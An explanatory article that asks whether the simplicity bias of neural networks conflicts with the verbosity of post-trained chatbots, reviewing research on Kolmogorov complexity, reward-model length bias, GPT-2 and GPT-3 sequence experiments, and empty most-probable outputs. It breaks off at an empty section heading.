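# Does the simplicity bias of neural networks conflict with the verbosity of post-trained language models?

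## What simplicity bias and verbosity mean, and why they seem to conflict

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a neural network, before or during training, to favour functions or patterns that have a short description. Researchers have reported it since the late 2010s, mostly in networks that classify things, and some of them credit it with much of deep learning's success. Verbosity is output length beyond what a request needs, such as five paragraphs with headings where one sentence would do. It is familiar to users of chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The two seem to conflict because these chatbots run on neural networks, and we might expect a network that favours simple solutions to give short answers.

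In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) asked four assistants to name the largest planet in the solar system. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model from 2023, replied only "Jupiter". DeepSeek-v3.2 wrote a bulleted list with the planet's diameter, mass, type and most famous storm, then restated that Jupiter is the largest. The additions were correct, but the user hadn't asked for them.

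Whether verbosity contradicts simplicity bias depends on what "simple" describes. There is also the question of what causes the verbosity, since any of an assistant's several training stages might make its answers long.

### How a language model writes, and how it stops

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network takes in the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens. The most probable complete output is the model's mode, and it can differ greatly from a typical sample.

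A language model stops generating when it produces the end token, one of the items in its vocabulary, so the probability of that token at each step determines how long answers are. If that probability were a constant 1%, outputs would average 100 tokens, and halving it to 0.5% would double the average to 200. In real models, the end token is very improbable in the middle of a clause and much more likely after a finished answer. Still, a modest shift in its probability at the few places where an answer could end is enough to change the answer's length a lot.

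Developers first pretrain a network by adjusting its weights to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. The resulting base model continues documents rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Further training turns the base model into a post-trained model, which answers requests. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during this process, so researchers can compare a model with its earlier versions.

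Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training on example requests paired with example answers. The model still learns to predict the next token, but it is trained only on predicting the tokens of the answer. Each example answer finishes with an end token, so the model learns where answers stop as well as what they contain. In a small exercise Lambert describes, a base model with about a billion weights at first rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred steps of SFT, it gives concise answers that end properly.

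Preference training comes next. People or other models compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores answers. They fit the scores so that the probability of someone preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An answer that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Both methods use judgements of whole answers, and an ordinary comparison doesn't record why someone preferred one answer to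 the other.

In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, an automatic check determines the reward, for example by testing whether the answer to a maths problem is right. Tülu 3, an openly documented family of post-trained models, was trained in all three stages, using about a million example answers, a million preference pairs and ten thousand checkable problems. Recipes have since become more complicated. Lambert describes several from 2026 in which developers train ten or so specialist models and then distil them into one, which makes it harder to tell how any single stage affected the finished assistant.

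### The function, the text and the rule

Kolmogorov complexity gives "short description" an exact meaning. For a string of characters, it is the length of the shortest program that prints the string. Take the sentence "The meeting starts at eleven." Counting the space after it, it has 30 characters. Repeated 100 times it fills 3,000 characters, yet one line of Python with 43 characters prints the lot:

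`print("The meeting starts at eleven. "*100)`

Suppose, by contrast, that a string consists of 100 characters picked at random from the 95 printable ones on an English keyboard. The obvious program quotes the string in full, and almost certainly nothing much shorter exists, because there are far fewer short programs than 100-character strings. Fewer than one such string in 10^19 can have a program of 90 characters or less. So the earlier text, though thirty times longer, has less than half the complexity of the random string.

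No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, so experimenters use stand-ins, typically the size of the string after compression. Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language. Changing the language shifts it by at most a constant, but Joe Carlsmith writes in the report *Scheming AIs* that it is unclear when such constants matter. He also distinguishes the length of a network's algorithm when written as ordinary code from the number of parameters the network uses to carry it out. He sets aside a third usage, in which "simpler" just means "more probable to begin with". That usage would make simplicity bias true by definition.

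Most research on simplicity bias concerns the function that the weights compute. For a language model, this is the entire map from any text to the probabilities of the next token. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that, in networks with random weights, a given simple function is more likely to appear than a given complex one. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) discusses a bound of the form P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b), where P(f) is the probability of drawing the function f, K(f) is a stand-in for its Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b do not depend on f. Under this bound, each complex function is very improbable, but most random draws could still land on one because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones.

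The text of a single output is distinct from the function that produces it, and its length has little to do with that function's complexity. If the software always picks the most probable token, then "run these weights on this prompt until the end token appears" is a program that produces the reply, however long the reply is. Given the weights and the prompt, a thousand-word answer is hardly more complex than a ten-word one.

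Simplicity can also describe the rule that governs a style of output. "Always answer in five headed points" takes 35 characters to write and produces long answers to every request. If a network already represents questions, headings and lists, adopting the rule may add very little complexity. Carlsmith similarly argues that what matters for goals is the extra complexity of using a concept the network already has, which may be tiny. But "always answer in one word" is an equally short rule, so a preference for short rules does not favour long answers over short ones. If anything, it favours a uniform style over one that fits each answer to its request, since fitting the answer requires some way of judging what the request needs.

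### What counts as verbose

The term "verbosity" is also ambiguous. The crudest measure is length in tokens or characters, which is easy to collect but doesn't account for what the text is meant to do. A 600-word proof may need every sentence, while nearly all of a 60-word reply to the question about the planet is unnecessary.

A compressor can measure redundancy instead. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) used the file compressor gzip to compare human and machine continuations of the same prompts. Compressibility depends on length, so the main comparison used texts of 466 to 489 words. The machine text compressed more on average. When longer and longer openings of each text were compressed, the human text levelled off after about 20 sentences, while the machine text kept becoming more compressible. The gap was smaller in posts from Reddit and from Moltbook,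 a platform where AI agents post. This is evidence of regularity in machine text, but gzip detects repeated strings of characters, so it largely misses a paragraph that restates the previous one in new words. It also wouldn't register DeepSeek's facts about Jupiter as redundant.

Unneeded content is closest to the definition of verbosity, but measuring it requires a standard for what is needed. Borisov and colleagues wrote the shortest answer they judged correct, clear and sufficient for each of 304 prompts, then counted how many extra characters each assistant produced. The median excess varied by an order of magnitude across 76 assistants. This method suits requests where a short answer is enough, such as a capital city or a one-line command, though Borisov and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of baselines was somewhat subjective even for these. It doesn't work for requests for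 advice or a tutorial.

Another approach is to have a model shorten its own answer. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) asked for succinct rewrites and compressed them. The compressed rewrites were 0.034 to 0.039 of the original size, compared with 0.073 for a single response compressed without shortening, so about half of the compressed bits could be dropped. However, some of those bits will have encoded only choices of wording, and some may have held details a reader would have wanted.

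### Three readings of the puzzle

Simplicity bias and verbosity seem to conflict if we assume that a network biased towards functions with short descriptions will also write plain, short text. Padding would then mean that simplicity bias is weak in large language models, or that post-training has overridden it. There is some support for a link between simple functions and simple text, since GPT models, even untrained ones, favour patterned sequences over irregular ones. But a patterned sequence can be any length. The meeting notice repeated 100 times is very simple text and also very bad padding, so a bias towards simple text would seem to predict repetition rather than brevity.

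One can also argue that the two facts cannot conflict, because simplicity bias is a property of the function a network learns and verbosity is a property of its outputs. A one-line program can print 3,000 characters, and a very complex program might answer every question with yes or no. This argument is hard to fault, and it resolves the apparent contradiction. It does not explain why assistants are verbose, though, and the way networks learn could still affect what they write.

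The remaining view is that simplicity bias helps cause verbosity, because length is an easy feature to learn. An answer's length is much easier to compute from the text than whether the answer is correct, relevant and well judged. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that the preferred answers in preference datasets are disproportionately the longer ones, and *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that easy features like length tend to dominate reward models. A language model trained against such a reward model will write longer answers.

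*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of when a learner should favour a simple shortcut over a more complex but accurate model. It treats learning as compression. A candidate model p takes L(p) bits to describe, plus D(p) bits of avoidable error on each of N training examples, and the ideal learner picks the candidate with the lowest total, L(p) + N·D(p). With little data, the description length dominates, which favours a crude shortcut. With more data, the errors add up, which favours a complex but accurate model. In an invented example, "prefer the longer answer" takes 100 bits to describe and adds 0.5 bits of avoidable error per comparison, while a fuller account of quality takes 1,100 bits and adds 0.1. The shortcut has the lower total up to 2,500 comparisons, and the fuller account has the lower total after that. The paper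 tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, with colour as the unreliable shortcut and shape as the reliable cue, and neural networks switched between features as the theory predicted. It did not test reward models, so applying the theory to length is an inference.

The theory also suggests a way to test this explanation. If reward models favour length only because it is easy to learn, that bias should weaken as they train on more comparisons. If people sometimes do want longer answers, no amount of data will remove it, because length is then part of what the reward model has to predict. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a result that suggests the second possibility: two methods of weakening the link between length and reward also lowered accuracy in predicting preferences, and more than doubled failures on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. *One Bias After Another*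 (2026) likewise notes that spurious correlation alone does not explain length bias well, and cites work by Hu and colleagues that separates an answer's desirability from the amount of information in it. It also reports that an older reward model rewards verbosity while state-of-the-art ones can overcorrect and penalise it, so an easily learned feature evidently does not always bias rewards in the same direction.

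Answers may grow longer even without a learned shortcut. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes reinforcement learning in which a checklist supplied the reward, and 90.2% of the checklist's weight went to things an answer should include. Answers grew longer there too. An objective that rewards answers for what they include will tend to produce long ones, whether or not the network has a simplicity bias. The main difficulty in testing the causal view is that the finished assistant looks the same whether its answers are long because length was easy to learn or because length was rewarded.

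### What a shared architecture rules out

A base model and its post-trained version normally have the same architecture. They differ in their weights and usually in the format of their prompts. So if the post-trained version writes longer answers, architecture alone can't explain the difference, and neither can a simplicity bias that comes only from architecture.

Post-training does not always make responses longer. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with an executive order, a gambling law, a treaty on plant varieties and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the same family, answered in two sentences. Lambert's other example compares two stages of post-training. Asked to explain RLHF, Tülu 3 70B wrote four paragraphs of prose after SFT.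 After a variant of DPO meant to control length, it wrote five numbered points with headings, followed by lists of applications and challenges. These single examples can't show how often such differences occur, but they are reason enough not to treat "post-training" as one cause with one effect.

One limit of the argument is that architecture may affect what a network learns easily in post-training. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* reports that simplicity bias begins to disappear in networks with certain activation functions (the formula each unit applies to its input) once the spread of the initial weights passes a threshold. Developers rarely use those settings, but the result shows that a network's design affects which functions it learns easily. A differently built network might have learned to write long answers more slowly, or faster, from the same preference data.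 Comparing a base model with its post-trained version cannot reveal this, because both have the same architecture. The variation among the 76 assistants that Borisov and colleagues measured cannot reveal it either, because those assistants differ in size, pretraining data and post-training all at once.

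## Untrained and pretrained GPT models favour patterned sequences

The claim that language models favour patterned text, as well as simple functions, rests largely on one set of experiments. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) wanted to explain why similar networks do well on many unrelated tasks. According to the "no free lunch" theorems of the 1990s, all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Goldblum and colleagues reply that almost all possible problems are patternless, whereas real data is full of patterns. For example, they compressed a large set of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but only to 837 megabytes after shuffling it. A learner that favours patterns will therefore beat chance on real problems. They found that even networks designed for images did well on tables of data unrelated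 to images, such as airline delays. They then tested whether GPT-3 and the older GPT-2, two families of language models from OpenAI, also favour patterns.

### How GPT-3 rated number sequences

The GPT-3 test needed sequences of known complexity, so Goldblum and colleagues generated them from small arithmetic formulas. Each formula is a tree whose leaves are either the number 2 or i, the position in the sequence. Each branching point adds, multiplies or divides the two parts below it, and division drops any remainder. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on as i counts up from 0. The researchers gave every tree a unique code, listed all the trees up to a small size, and defined the complexity of a sequence as the length of the shortest code that produces it. Dividing 2 × i by 2 gives the same sequence as i alone, so the shorter formula determines that sequence's complexity. This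 measure is like Kolmogorov complexity with a programming language so limited that the shortest program can be found by listing them all.

They fed each sequence to GPT-3 digit by digit, with commas between the terms, and added up the log-probabilities of the correct digits. The average total fell steadily as complexity rose, so the probability itself fell exponentially. A model with no bias towards simple sequences would have produced a flat line. The largest version, Davinci, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions such as Ada. All the versions gave the correct digits higher probabilities as a sequence went on, and the probabilities rose faster in the larger versions.

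Some of this may reflect skill at arithmetic. A constant run of 2s fills thirty digits with thirty identical terms. The first ten fourth powers (0, 1, 16, 81 and so on) fill 28 digits, but each takes three multiplications, and a model that has spotted the pattern still has to work out that the tenth is 6561. So a low probability can mean that the model failed at the calculation. GPT-3 had also been trained on a great deal of text, much of it presumably containing counting, multiplication tables and other simple sequences, so the result doesn't show whether the preference is built into the network or learned from that text.

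### GPT-2 before and after pretraining

To separate the two, Goldblum and colleagues used GPT-2, whose architecture anyone can download and fill with random weights. They limited it to two tokens, which we can write as 0 and 1, and had it generate ten-token strings. Here the complexity of a string is the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated and cut off at ten tokens. A string of ten 0s has complexity 1, 0101010101 has complexity 2, and 0010010010 has complexity 3. Only two of the 1,024 possible strings have complexity 1, while 284 have the maximum of 10.

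Untrained GPT models generated a million strings, with new random weights drawn for each. Simpler strings turned up exponentially more often. An untrained network could also guess the next token of a simple string better than chance. It must do worse than chance on some other strings, because its average accuracy over all 1,024 possible strings must be exactly 50%.

In a second test, Goldblum and colleagues sampled 100,000 strings of 100 tokens from each model and compared their average complexity with that of uniformly random strings, which was 98.36.

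| GPT-2 version | Mean complexity with random weights | Mean complexity after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |

All six p-values round to 0.0000, but with 100,000 samples even a tiny difference will be statistically significant. The untrained models were only about 0.4% below the uniform baseline, or roughly 0.18 standard deviations when calculated from the reported t-statistics of around −40. The pretrained models were 38% to 53% below it, or between 1.1 and 1.5 standard deviations.

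Complex strings outnumber simple ones, just as complex functions do, and the imbalance grows with length. This can explain why the untrained networks had an exponential preference for simple strings at length 10 and almost none, on average, at length 100. There are about 10^30 strings of 100 bits, and only two of them are constant. Even if a network produced constant strings a billion billion times more often than coin flips would, we'd expect to wait over 100 billion samples to see one. A strong preference between individual strings can therefore have very little effect on typical output.

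Before training, the three models had almost the same average despite their different sizes. After pretraining, the larger models produced simpler strings. This suggests that most of the preference in a finished base model comes from learning on structured text. Architecture could still account for more than 0.4%, because it also affects how readily a network learns the patterns in its training data, which can't be measured with random weights. A base model therefore already mixes built-in and learned preferences, so when a post-trained model differs from it, the difference can't be treated as a departure from the architecture's preferences alone.

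### Every test fixed the length

GPT-3 rated sequences of up to thirty digits, and GPT-2 generated exactly ten or a hundred tokens. Goldblum and colleagues had a good reason for the thirty-digit limit. Each additional token lowers the probability of a sequence, so without a limit, longer sequences would have scored worse simply for being longer. This effect is so strong that the most probable output of some models is empty. But the limit also means that the experiments compared strings of the same length and didn't test whether the models would stop, so none of the results measures a preference for short outputs.

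The block measure used for GPT-2 wouldn't have detected a preference for short sequences, because ten 0s and ten thousand 0s both have complexity 1. There is also no reason to expect an untrained model to be brief. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, one of which ends the text. If an untrained model gave every token the same probability, it would write about 50,000 tokens on average before stopping, solely because of the size of its vocabulary.

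Goldblum and colleagues describe the tendency of trained language models to get stuck repeating themselves as an example of the broader preference for low complexity. If they are right, the one visible effect of this preference on ordinary text is to make it longer. However, a model stuck in a loop looks quite different from an assistant that adds headings and background facts to a simple answer, so this is weak evidence that simplicity bias causes verbosity.

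### Where the preference comes from

The untrained GPT-2 experiment extended earlier work on classifiers. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so any function the network computes can be written as a string of 128 bits, one for each combination. There are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. They estimated by extrapolation that the functions' probabilities spanned 39 orders of magnitude. Every function that appeared often had a bit string that was easy to compress. The network's output is always a single bit, so this experiment isn't evidence about output length either.

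Another weakness of this early work was that nobody could reduce the bias to see its effect. Mingard, Rees and colleagues did so in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by widening the spread of the initial weights in networks with the tanh activation function. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the rest. Networks with a spread of 1 made far fewer errors than networks with a spread of 8 when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

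Even at a spread of 8, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times more probable than the average function. Most random draws still gave a complex function, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity. At a spread of 1, the probability of each function fell with complexity about as fast as the number of functions grew, so the draws were distributed almost evenly across levels of complexity. The paper argues that this near-exact cancellation, together with structured data, is a key reason deep networks work.

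In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues looked at which parts of a network create the bias. They gave networks of many designs random weights and measured how complex the resulting functions were. The ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, gave simple functions at any depth and any scale of weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, the functions became much more complex as depth or scale increased. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, stopped the scale of the weights from affecting complexity. Residual connections, which let a signal skip past a layer, lowered complexity. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention does, raised it. Transformers, the design behind GPT models, contain some components that lower complexity and others that raise it.

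They then ran a version of the GPT-2 test, in which they gave an untrained GPT-2 one random token as a prompt and had it generate 100 more, always choosing the most probable next token. They averaged the compressibility of 1,000 such sequences. The standard model, which uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, produced fairly simple sequences. Switching to ReLU made them simpler, and switching to tanh or sine made them more complex. This independently supports the finding on untrained models, again at a fixed length. It also suggests that the bias comes from particular popular components rather than from neural networks in general.

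In later work from the same group, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied when the bias is useful by learning the activation function from data. For image classification, the learned function was very close to GELU. For predicting numerical values, and for many of 16 tabular datasets, the learned functions were irregular and helped the network learn more complex solutions. On the tabular datasets, this closed the usual gap between neural networks and decision trees.

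Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did much the same inside transformers in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, and also learned a replacement for part of the attention mechanism. The altered models learned four-digit addition two to three times faster, but a design tuned for one algorithmic task seldom helped with another. The gains on English text and computer code were small but consistent, and carried over much better between datasets. They present these results as a challenge to Goldblum and colleagues' view that one architecture can suit a vast range of tasks. Standard transformers seem close to a good design for language but poor at learning algorithms, so their simplicity bias may be less universal than the GPT-2 experiments imply.

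The optimiser, the rule for updating the weights, may also affect simplicity bias, although Goldblum and colleagues thought the bias came mostly from the architecture. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) studies simplified linear models in which ordinary gradient training learns one component at a time, with one attention head growing while the others stay near zero. The paper shows that a simplified form of Muon, an optimiser that developers also use for large models, removes this simplicity bias in the order of learning. It is still a conjecture that the same happens in full transformers. If it does, two base models with identical architectures and data could differ in how strongly they favour simple solutions.

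### Which kind of simplicity?

So far "simple" has mostly meant "easy to compress". In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) collects half a dozen other definitions that researchers use. Under these, a function might count as simple if it varies slowly, if a smaller network could learn it, or if the boundary it draws between classes has few bends. Paren expects the definitions to agree in most practical cases, but they can differ in specially built cases. The standard example is parity, the function that outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1.

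Parity has a very short program. But it is as complex as possible by another common measure, sensitivity, which adds up, over all the inputs, the chance that flipping that input changes the output:

I[f] = Σᵢ Pr(f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped))

Flipping any one bit changes the parity of five bits, so parity has a sensitivity of 5. Flipping a bit changes a majority vote among five bits only when the other four are tied, which happens 37.5% of the time, so the majority vote has a sensitivity of 1.875. A learner biased towards short programs should favour both functions, whereas one biased towards low sensitivity should strongly favour the majority vote.

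Transformers favour low-sensitivity functions more than LSTMs do, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained both types on inputs with some bits flipped at random but with the correct labels, then tested them on clean inputs. On majority votes over a few bits, the median of 300 transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels. On randomly chosen functions of a few bits, the transformers typically failed on clean inputs, even when their accuracy on noisy data was close to the best achievable. The function that best predicts the labels from noisy inputs is usually less sensitive than the true one, and the transformers learned that function instead.

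Parity was an exception. It is the best prediction rule for noisy inputs as well as clean ones, and transformers learned a four-bit parity from noisy data more often than LSTMs did. So a transformer can learn a very sensitive function if no alternative fits the data well.

Paren compared small GPT-style transformers with plain multilayer networks on longer parities. The transformers handled noise better but did poorly on the more complex functions, while the plain networks improved steadily with more data. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings. More surprisingly, adding examples could lower the transformers' accuracy when the number of training steps was fixed. In one comparison, accuracy was lower with 240,000 examples than with 8,000, even though the larger run also used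 a wider network and twice as many steps.

This complicates the compression theory of Marty and colleagues, in which more data should push a learner from a crude shortcut towards a complex but accurate solution. Paren found that the transformers also had low accuracy on their training data, so the problem was slow learning rather than a preference for something simpler. The theory's ideal learner has unlimited time to find the best solution, unlike a real network. If a reward model still favours length after training on more comparisons, researchers would need to check whether it had finished learning.

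*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues that sensitivity has shortcomings as a measure of simplicity in transformers, and proposes noise stability instead.

*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* reports a result that bears more directly on length. Teney and colleagues trained a standard transformer to copy sequences of 2 to 10 tokens, and it failed completely on longer ones, even though the rule for copying is very short and works for an input of any length. A rule that is short in English or Python may be hard for a network to learn in its general form. So we can't assume that a style such as "always answer in five headed points" comes easily to a language model just because we can state it in a few words.

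The program-length definition also has theoretical support. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) studies looped transformers, which apply the same block of computation repeatedly until a halting unit switches on, and whose weights can take only a fixed set of values. Musat proves that the smallest total size of weights needed to compute a function f grows in proportion to K(f)/log₂ K(f), where K(f) is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. Developers commonly train networks with weight decay, which constantly pushes weights to be smaller. If training found the best possible solution with weight decay, it would come close to finding the shortest program. Musat claims this only for the best possible solution, and doubts that networks drawn from the usual random distributions follow the same rule.

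These networks can write outputs of any length, but K(f) measures only the length of the program, so even this tight link between training and short programs does not imply a preference for short outputs.

Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, question whether "simple" should mean "short" in the first place. They use singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of models such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights can give the same predictions. In this theory, how strongly n training examples favour a solution depends approximately on

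n·L + λ·log n

where L is the solution's average error, λ is a measure of complexity called the learning coefficient, and a lower total is better. In classical statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters, so fewer parameters does mean simpler. In neural networks, λ depends on how quickly predictions get worse as the weights move away from the solution, and a count of parameters no longer gives the answer.

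Murfet and Troiani apply this to computer programs by giving each symbol some chance of being misread. This turns the separate programs into points in a continuous space, where λ is defined. If a symbol has two possible values and the program still gives the right output after any s misreadings of it, that symbol adds at most 1/(s + 2) to λ. The limit is 1/2 if a single misreading can spoil the output, and 1/3 if the program tolerates one. A program can gain this tolerance by running the calculation several times and taking a majority vote. So of two equally long and equally accurate programs, a Bayesian learner can favour the one that corrects its own errors.

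On this account, two programs that compute the same function can differ in simplicity, whereas K(f) is the same for both. How closely gradient training resembles Bayesian learning is an open question, so the argument doesn't establish that real networks prefer error-correcting programs. If they do, the repetition is in the internal computation, and the output text need not be longer.

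## The most probable answer of a base model is often no answer

The experiments on bit strings and number sequences all fixed the length of the output. When researchers let the length vary and search for a language model's most probable complete output, they often find the empty one, which consists of the end token alone. The most probable output, or mode, may be nothing like a typical sample. So although no text is simpler than the empty one, this result may not be good evidence that base models favour short, simple answers and that post-training overrides the preference.

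The thesis *Making the Most of your Model* (Yoshida, 2023) illustrates this with a coin that comes up heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, because heads is the likelier outcome on every toss. That sequence is about 11 million times as probable as any one sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. However, more than 10^28 sequences have 60 heads and only one has 100, so in practice we'd get between 50 and 70 heads about 97% of the time and never see 100. A sample from a language model is like one series of tosses, so to find out how long a model's answers usually are, we need to look at samples rather than the most probable answer.

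### How exact search finds the mode

Nobody can check every possible output, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more possible translations of up to 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe. Translation systems have usually relied on beam search, which extends a fixed number of promising partial translations one token at a time and drops the rest. Beam search is fast, but it can miss the most probable translation.

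In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) described an exact search for the mode, the model's most probable translation. This works because each extra token lowers a translation's probability. If the search has found a complete translation with a probability of 1 in 5,000, it can discard any partial translation whose probability has fallen below that, along with all its continuations. The search follows one branch at a time, trying the end token first at each step, and raises the threshold whenever it finds a more probable complete translation. When no branches remain, the most probable translation found is the mode.

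*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that its version of the problem is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast in every case. The problem is easier for real translation models. In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) found the mode for about half of their test sentences within 1,000 steps, and for all of them within a million.

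Stahlberg and Byrne searched for the mode, or most probable translation, of each of 2,169 test sentences in a system that translated English into German. The mode was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. Beam search, keeping ten partial translations at each step, never gave an empty translation, and its output was on average as long as the human translations. It missed the mode for 57.7% of the sentences, and its translations were far better as a result. Picking the most probable token at every step gave no empty translations either, because the end token is very improbable at the first step and some other token is always more probable. Three other systems, including two that weren't transformers, had empty modes for between 25.8% and 47.7% of sentences.

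Translation researchers had already noticed that more thorough searches gave shorter output. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (Murray and Chiang, 2018) tested a Russian–English system. When the search kept ten partial translations at each step (a beam of ten), the output was 90% as long as the human translations. With a beam of 1,000, it was 31% as long, and 37.3% of the translations were empty. Adding a fixed bonus to a translation's score for each word it contained mostly solved the problem.

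### Empty modes in LLaMA and two models fine-tuned from it

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, extended exact search to language models with 7 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of instructions, they found the mode, or most probable response, of the base model LLaMA-7B and of Alpaca and Guanaco, two models fine-tuned from it to answer requests.

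| Model | Prompts with an empty mode | Probability of an empty answer (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| Alpaca | 16.0% | 1.8 in 100,000 |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | 2.5 in 1,000,000 |

On a typical prompt, we'd have to draw about 9,000 samples from base LLaMA to expect one empty answer. Yet for most prompts, the empty answer is still more probable than any other.

An empty answer can be the most probable one because the probability of any particular long answer is tiny. Suppose a model gave every token of its best answer a probability of 90%, which would be unusually confident. An answer of 87 tokens would then have a probability of 0.9^87, or about 1.0 in 10,000, which is less than the probability of LLaMA's empty answer. Guanaco's empty answer is about 45 times less probable than LLaMA's, but this only raises the length at which a long answer becomes less probable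 than an empty one to 123 tokens.

When base LLaMA's mode was not empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with a single answer, such as the name of Google's email service. Its mode was empty for a question about the best way to drink coffee. Some non-empty modes were also poor answers. LLaMA's mode sometimes repeated the prompt, and for 46 of the 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's was a tag meaning "no output", which also appears in its training data.

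### How a perfectly trained model can have an empty mode

Yoshida and colleagues argue that these modes need not come from any fault in the model. Suppose a prompt has N equally good answers. The training data usually contains one of them, but a fraction ε of the time it contains one of M equally common bad outputs instead, such as an empty text. A perfectly trained model gives each good answer a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad output a probability of ε/M. The bad outputs are more probable than any good answer when

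ε > M/(M + N)

A short sentence might have 20 good translations. With 10 bad outputs, the threshold is 10/30, so a third of the training data would have to be bad before a bad output became the mode. A scientific paper might have 2^100 good abstracts, which is the number of ways to make 100 yes-or-no choices. With 10 bad outputs, the threshold falls to about 8 in 10^30. Even if only one training example in a trillion were bad, the mode would still be a bad output, although only about one sample in a trillion would be bad.

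Actual training data can be much noisier than this. Yoshida found that 0.39% of the 1.9 million German–English pairs in Europarl, a widely used collection of translations from the European Parliament, had German text but no English. At that rate, the empty translation is the most probable one once a sentence has more than about 256 equally likely good translations, which is how many eight yes-or-no choices of wording produce.

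A model's most probable output is empty when empty outputs turn up occasionally and good answers are so varied that each one is rarer. This argument doesn't depend on the architecture or on any preference for simple functions.

### Do base models favour brevity?

In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) drew 1,000 samples per sentence from translation systems for German, Sinhala and Nepali, each to and from English. The samples were roughly as long as human translations, while beam search output was usually shorter. If base models favoured brevity, we'd expect the samples to be short. Depending on the system and test set, between 2.8% and 33.3% of sentences had any empty samples, and those usually had just one. In one test set, all 1,000 samples were different for 87.3% of the sentences. When probability is spread over so many outputs, even the most probable one can be very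 rare. Eikema and Aziz did not search for the exact most probable outputs of these systems, so they couldn't confirm how many were empty.

In a Chinese–English system that Yoshida and colleagues searched, the most probable translation was empty more often for longer sentences, even though the probability of an empty translation fell slightly. This is probably because longer sentences have many more good translations, so the probability of each one falls much faster than that of the empty translation.

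Whether the mode is empty depends less on the length of the answer than on the number of possible answers. Yoshida reports that when Alpaca was asked to recite the Declaration of Independence, its mode was the first 151 tokens of the preamble. When it was asked for a brief paragraph on the benefits of attending Arizona State University, its mode was empty. A good paragraph could be shorter than 151 tokens, but there are many ways to write one and only one correct way to recite the Declaration.

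Stahlberg and colleagues found the same contrast between translation and grammar correction when they trained transformers with the same architecture for both tasks. A sentence with a mistake usually has few good corrections, and the most probable one received 40% of the probability on average. More thorough searches made the translations shorter and worse but did not harm the corrections, so the architecture alone can't explain the short translations.

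The fall from 70.7% empty modes in LLaMA to 7.7% in Guanaco therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning lengthened the typical answer. Fine-tuning made the model less likely to stop at once, and it may also have made the answers more alike, which would help a real answer become the mode. The comparison is also weaker because the researchers gave base LLaMA prompts in Alpaca's format, which it had never been trained to answer. Yoshida notes that stopping at once may be correct for some of the web text LLaMA was trained on.

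### Rival explanations

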